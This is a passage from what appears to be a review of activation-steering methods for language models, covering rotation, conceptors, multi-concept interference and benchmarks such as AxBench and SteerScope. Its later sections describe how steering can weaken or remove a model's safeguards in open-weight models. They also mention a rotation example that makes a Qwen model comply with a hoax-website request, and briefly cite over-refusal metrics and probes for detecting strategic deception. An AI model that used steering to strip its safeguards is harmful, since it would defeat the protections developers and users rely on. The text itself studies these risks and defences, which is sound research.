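| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The pass rates leave out cases where no steering was acceptable. Of all 56 cases, only 16 percent passed at the 1-point budget. Some of those failures may be due to the limited number of questions rather than a real loss. The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions much better, with the probability of the intended answer rising by an average of 12 points on both old and new questions.

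Passing also guaranteed little about abilities outside the three benchmarks. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by about 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result. In open-ended answers, some steered Llama 3.1 responses reached the 4,096-token limit without finishing.

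### Ways to keep more of the model's ability

Plain addition pushes every token by the same amount, including tokens that already express the concept. Herbster and colleagues instead measure how far each token's activation lies along the steering direction, and change only those below a threshold. One version moves these activations to a fixed target. The other reflects them across the threshold, so that the size of the push depends on how far below it they were. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 6:

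| Position before steering | Moved to the target | Reflected |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to counteract the prompts. All the methods largely restored honesty and compassion. Plain addition lowered scores on all three general benchmarks, including MMLU and MT-Bench, even at its best setting, and produced the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved ability best. The fixed-target method nearly matched it, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, text unrelated to honesty fell near or below the threshold, so the method pushed it all the way to the target.

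Because the residual stream mixes information of every kind, Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that produce a persona and steered those instead. In each of their two main models, three attention heads in one layer contributed most for all six personas. The researchers then compared how strongly each method could express or suppress a persona while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Steering only those heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. For amplifying humour in Qwen, the average achievable score was 61 out of 100, against 18 for the usual addition to the residual stream. Three of the four exceptions came from amplifying harmful personas in Llama, and the fourth was in Qwen. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, which would make the method harder to apply.

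Vu and Nguyen rotate the activation instead of adding to it. They argue that many current models rescale activations before each attention and multi-layer-perceptron step, which removes most information about length and leaves direction. Rotation keeps the length fixed, so the practitioner chooses an angle and no longer needs to adjust α to the size of the activations. The activation rotates within a fixed plane that contains the concept's direction, and its components outside that plane don't change. In one example, rotating to 20 degrees made a Qwen model refuse to create a hoax website, and rotating to 200 degrees made it comply. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already align with the target concept.

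They report that general performance held up across models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but their benchmarks had 100 questions each, too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points. Izawa and colleagues see rotation as compatible with their approach, because rotation concerns how to steer and their approach concerns where, but they did not test the combination.

### Several concepts at once

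Practitioners often want more than one change, such as making a model both more truthful and harder to manipulate. They can add both vectors, but if the vectors aren't orthogonal, each changes the effect of the other. If two vectors of length 1 are each applied at a strength of 5 and the cosine between them is −0.4, the activation moves only 3 units along each direction. If the cosine is 0.4, it moves 7 units, which may be too far.

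The combined vector is also longer. If the quadratic loss in performance depends on its total length, two equally long vectors at right angles cause twice the loss of one, and two with a cosine of 0.4 cause 2.8 times the loss. Strengths that are safe for each vector alone may therefore be harmful when the vectors are combined.

Raj measured how much behaviours affect one another by steering each of the seven and recording changes in the other six, at seven depths in four models. When two vectors had a positive cosine, steering one behaviour was somewhat more likely to increase the other as well (a correlation of 0.29). The size of the cosine was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.04), so checking the angle between two vectors is a poor substitute for testing them. Spillover was largest about 42 percent of the way through the model, where it averaged 3.6 percentage points,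 compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at other depths. Steering also worked best near that depth in three of the four models, so steering elsewhere to reduce spillover may also weaken the intended effect.

One remedy is to inject each vector at a different layer. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked better than adding one combined vector. Each vector can be added at the layer that suits its concept, but this cannot fully separate the concepts because a vector added at layer 12 is still in the residual stream when another is added at layer 15. Another method, Sparse Activation Control, controls safety, factuality and bias through different attention heads. This works only if the concepts rely on different heads, and the personas that Izawa and colleagues studied relied on the same three heads.

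Conceptors replace the vector with a matrix. The practitioner collects activations that express a concept and describes the region they occupy as an ellipsoid, long in directions where the activations are large and short where they are small. In the standard definition,

C = M(M + γ⁻²I)⁻¹

where M is the average of each activation multiplied by its own transpose, I is the identity matrix, and γ controls how permissive the conceptor is. Multiplying an activation by C keeps most of its component in a direction the concept uses and shrinks the rest. With γ = 1, a direction in which the mean squared activation is 9 keeps 90 percent of its component, and one in which it is 0.1 keeps 9 percent.

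Conceptors can be combined with logical operations. AND keeps the directions found in both concepts, and OR keeps those found in either. If one conceptor keeps 90 percent of a direction and the other keeps 9 percent, AND keeps about 9 percent and OR about 90. This is a more principled way to combine concepts than adding vectors, which only sums their effects. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that conceptors outperformed additive steering on tasks such as giving antonyms and translating, and combined goals more effectively.

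Those experiments used two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, on tasks with clear right answers, unlike honesty or tone. A conceptor is also much larger than a vector, with nearly 17 million numbers for activations of 4,096 dimensions. Estimating it takes plenty of data, because 1,000 activations span at most 1,000 dimensions and the formula sets everything in the remaining 3,096 to zero. AND also removes most of the activation when two concepts use mostly different directions.

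### Images and video

Bartoszcze and colleagues expect similar interference when a model handles text, images and video together. A concept such as safety has to apply to all three, because an attacker can put a harmful request in a picture as well as in words. In their example of a cooking video, a direction that means "happier" in text may do something else to the images. They suggest using a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, to measure whether an image has moved closer to the intended description.

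Tokenization adds a separate difficulty when a model converts images into discrete codes. A small change to an image may leave a code the same or switch it abruptly to another, so there is no useful gradient for working out how to change the input. Researchers can substitute a smooth approximation, but this tends to make the model's predictions overconfident, and the restored gradients also help attackers design harmful images.

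Difference in means needs no gradients, so Bartoszcze and colleagues overstate how far non-differentiable image tokenization blocks steering when they write that representation engineering requires a differentiable space. A practitioner can run contrasting images through the model, record the activations after tokenization, and average the differences, as with text. Tokenization is an obstacle for methods that must trace gradients back to the original image. For simple steering vectors, the harder problem is whether a direction found in one medium has the same effect in another.

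## Testing the result and its effects on safety

### From multiple choice to open text

Bartoszcze and colleagues complain that researchers test each method differently. Papers on truthfulness mostly use TruthfulQA, often only its multiple-choice version, which is easy to score but resembles few of the tasks people give a chatbot. Papers on safety use BeaverTails, AdvBench, HarmBench, ToxiGen or smaller benchmarks, so two defences are rarely tested against the same attacks.

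Much of this complaint comes from a short paper by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, which sets four requirements for a test of steering. The test should use open-ended text, because that is what a steered model will usually have to write. It should measure likelihoods, the probabilities the model gives to different words, as well as the words it produces. Its scores should be comparable across behaviours, and it should include a baseline, such as the same model without steering.

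Two of their examples show why the first two requirements matter. They used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, or willing to accept correction, and asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. When the question included "Yes" and "No" options, the model authorized the change. When it did not, the model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

In the other example, they steered the model towards short-sightedness and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. It preferred the "latter", but "immediate" was just as probable, at 39 percent, and short-sighted words together had more than half of the probability. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words were short-sighted. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite this case as a sign that steering had caused no fundamental shift in behaviour. However, the shift in probabilities was large,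 and whether it showed in the text depended on chance.

Pres and colleagues then tested CAA and Inference-Time Intervention on 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. Inference-Time Intervention made truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely, by similar amounts. CAA used against hallucination worked mainly by making false answers less likely. CAA for corrigibility and short-sightedness did not make the intended answers more likely. Pres and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overstated the success of some interventions. But their own test meets the first requirement only approximately, because it measures how likely the steered model is to produce GPT-4's answers instead of having the model write its own.

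### A standard score, and the lead of prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had steered models write their own answers, and did so on a large scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and prepared 144 training examples for each. They then steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

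overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero overall.

The same study tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. These are averages over both models and two layers in each:

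| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Representation Finetuning (LoReFT) | 0.74 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.62 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Difference in means was also better for reading representations than for controlling them. It was among the best methods for detection, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's.

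The result contradicts Bartoszcze and colleagues' claim that steering from prompts is "less powerful" than representation engineering. They infer this because a prompt works from outside the model. They also report that CAA outperformed system prompts, but that finding came from the paper that introduced CAA and covered only a few behaviours.

Fine-tuning also did well, whereas most of the papers Wehner and colleagues counted had favoured representation engineering. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT, the runner-up, as fine-tuning, while the survey counts it as representation engineering.

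### The defence of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did worse on AxBench than difference in means, a much simpler method. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the choice of features was to blame. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but that feature may have little effect on what the model writes. Steering with a feature that responded to the word "primary" did nothing at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones. Steering with another feature, which strongly affected the output, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

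They therefore gave each feature an output score, which measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of its associated words. When they dropped features with low output scores, the larger model's AxBench results rose to 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31. These results are about three times what Wu and colleagues had reported and about half of what prompting achieved.

Some of the gain came from rerunning the test. Before any filtering, Arad and colleagues obtained scores of 0.29 and 0.39, compared with the original 0.19 and 0.14. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference. Filtering then raised their unfiltered scores by 86 and 21 percent. The filtered average also omits concepts whose features failed the filter, while the rival methods' averages include these hard cases.

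Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. With these, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on AxBench but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reason not to judge what a sparse autoencoder has found inside a model by these scores, though the unfairness matters less to a practitioner who just wants a tool that works.

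### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench would not notice if a steered model became worse at math or easier to manipulate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a broader suite called SteerScope, with 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the answers express the concept. Eleven cover side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, math and strict instruction-following
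- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. No steering method beat prompting at getting the models to express the concepts without also causing larger side effects on average. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns to mimic the effect of a written prompt by changing activations at every layer. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 12 percent of their range.

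The next table gives results for the larger model on 50 concepts. Each cell shows the change on English prompts, then the average change on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
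| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

Steering has improved since AxBench. On AxBench's overall score, A-PSR beats the written prompt on English instructions, gaining 1.18 compared with 1.03. But A-PSR needs plenty of data. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, it gained 0.91, less than the written prompt's 1.06.

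Prompting again performs best when the wider side effects are included. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven metrics to check whether this result depended on weighting them equally. Some other method or setting beat the written prompt on both effect and side effects in fewer than 0.2 percent of the weightings. The figure was 8 to 11 percent when a few metrics received nearly all the weight.

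Prompting is still not best for every purpose. A-PSR has greater drawbacks than the written prompt, but it has a stronger effect and practitioners can adjust its strength, which some users will want.

The intended effect mostly carried over to other languages, but the side effects were larger. Of the 13 methods with a clear overall benefit in English on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more in other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. A practitioner who checks a vector only in English could easily miss the larger side effects.

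The study is limited by its models, which both date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Most methods acted only at layer 20, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model but 48 percent through the larger. That probably hurt simple vectors in the smaller model, where difference in means had scored 0.30 at layer 10 in AxBench but 0.18 at layer 20. The concepts also come from AxBench, and many are topics or words that a prompt can name. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that the labels miss more abstract ideas.

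GPT-4o-mini scored answers of at most 128 tokens for concept expression, relevance and fluency, so these scores are weak evidence about long texts. In an earlier check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between the raters. This moderate agreement is enough to detect large differences between methods, but not to rank methods with similar scores.

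### Other benchmarks and the lack of a common standard

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which tests steering towards increasingly specific targets. One series begins with expressing autonomy, narrows to presenting decisions as self-made, and ends with using the word "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means scored 2.76 out of 4 on the broadest targets but only 0.07 on the most specific. RePS, which trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers, fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3. A particular word is easy to request in a prompt but hard to specify with an average over many different answers.

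Prompting also scored best overall on the two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families. But on broad personality targets in Gemma, difference in means matched the best prompting score of 3.10, and at the middle level RePS scored 3.48 to prompting's 3.27. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering is better suited to dispositions than to specific knowledge. It also suggests that a benchmark consisting mostly of topics understates what steering can do.

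Yang and colleagues describe three narrower benchmarks from 2026. SteeringSafety examines how steering one behaviour affects others from nine safety perspectives. FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether control and general ability hold up when conditions change, using a single setting for each method. CLaS-Bench covers steering in 32 languages.

The field still has no common standard. AxBench's scoring comes closest, since Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both combine concept, relevance and fluency scores in a harmonic mean. But they use different concepts, scales and judges, and the rerun by Arad and colleagues shows that scores can differ greatly even on the same benchmark. Of the four requirements set by Pres and colleagues, these three suites now routinely include open-ended text, comparison across behaviours and baselines, but not the likelihood of the target behaviour. All three measure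 the effect of steering from generated text, so they could miss a shift like the one in the car example.

### Steering as a defence

Bartoszcze and colleagues report strong results for several defences. Circuit Breakers reduced the rate of harmful outputs by over 90 percent under various attacks on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. KL-Then-Steer stopped 44 percent of jailbreaks on Llama-2-Chat-7B and preserved general ability better than system prompts or LoRA did. Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning, which uses activations to find and remove harmful examples from training data, reduced harmfulness by up to 27.8 percent.

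These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they cannot be used to rank the defences because they come from different models and attacks and measure different things. A 90 percent reduction could mean a fall from 50 to 5 harmful answers in 100, or from 10 to 1. A defence that stops 44 percent of jailbreaks still lets more than half through. Attackers also adapt to a defence once they know about it, so success against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well the defence will work later.

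Reading activations could also help catch a model that is deceiving its users. The survey is more cautious about this use and reports early experiments in which linear probes alone were not enough to detect strategic deception.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

Steering for a harmless purpose can also affect safety. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering changed a model's social bias, refusals and susceptibility to jailbreaks. They suggest the cause may be entanglement between concepts, which the overlapping directions described earlier would also produce.

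Some weak interventions unintentionally improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, reversing the vector removed the MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the concept rather than on slightly disturbing the model in general.

An average over many metrics can hide a serious loss of safety. If jailbreaks succeeded 33 percentage points more often and nothing else changed, SteerScope's average side effect would rise by only 3 points. Rankings based on refusals of harmless requests also correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. Anyone who steers a deployed model should therefore test jailbreaks and refusals separately, even when the steering's purpose is unrelated to safety.

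### Dual use

Anyone who has a model's weights can use steering to strengthen or weaken its safeguards. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that one defensive method, Adversarial Representation Engineering, can both reinforce a model's alignment and remove it. Steering has also recovered information that developers had tried to remove from models.

The risk is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, because a company that offers its model only through a website or programming interface can keep outsiders away from the activations. Pres and colleagues point out that, besides steering an open model, users can often undo its safety fine-tuning and return it to its earlier, harmful behaviour.

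The survey presents the same freedom as a benefit, praising representation engineering for letting users set their own values instead of accepting the developer's. People can disagree about whether an intervention removes a safeguard or an unjustified restriction. This question is already a practical one for Wisent, the lead author's company, which has a benchmark for removing a model's "censorship".

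Bartoszcze and colleagues call for two kinds of protection, the first being a reliable way to detect tampered representations. Steering a model during use leaves its stored weights unchanged, so comparing its file with the original would not reveal the tampering. A check would have to examine the model's activations or behaviour. The survey describes a related tool, Representation Encoding Fingerprints, which compares two models' activations to determine whether one derives from the other. It can identify a copied model even after fine-tuning, but it does not establish whether the model is safe.

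The second is a way to build in a beneficial representation so that nobody can remove it. The closest method in the survey is Representation Noising, which removes information about harmful content from a model's activations before release, making harmful behaviour much harder to restore through further training. "Irreversible" is probably too ambitious a goal, because someone with the weights and enough data and computing power can change any part of the model. A more realistic aim is to make removing a safeguard take about as much data and computing power as training a harmful model from scratch.

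### Bias and suppressed viewpoints

The survey's other ethical concerns, amplified bias and suppressed viewpoints, can both occur in the same model. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite a study of a model that still showed gender bias after safety training but refused to discuss race and religion. Steering such a model towards more refusals could make it less useful on those subjects without removing the bias.

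SteerScope measures the first worry with two bias metrics. One tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open, and the other tests whether stereotypes distort its answers when the text provides the answer. Suppression is harder to measure. The rate of refusals on harmless requests catches the most obvious cases, but a steered model can also answer every question and leave out one side of a dispute without saying so. To detect that, a tester would have to compare the views in its answers with those of the unsteered model, topic by topic.
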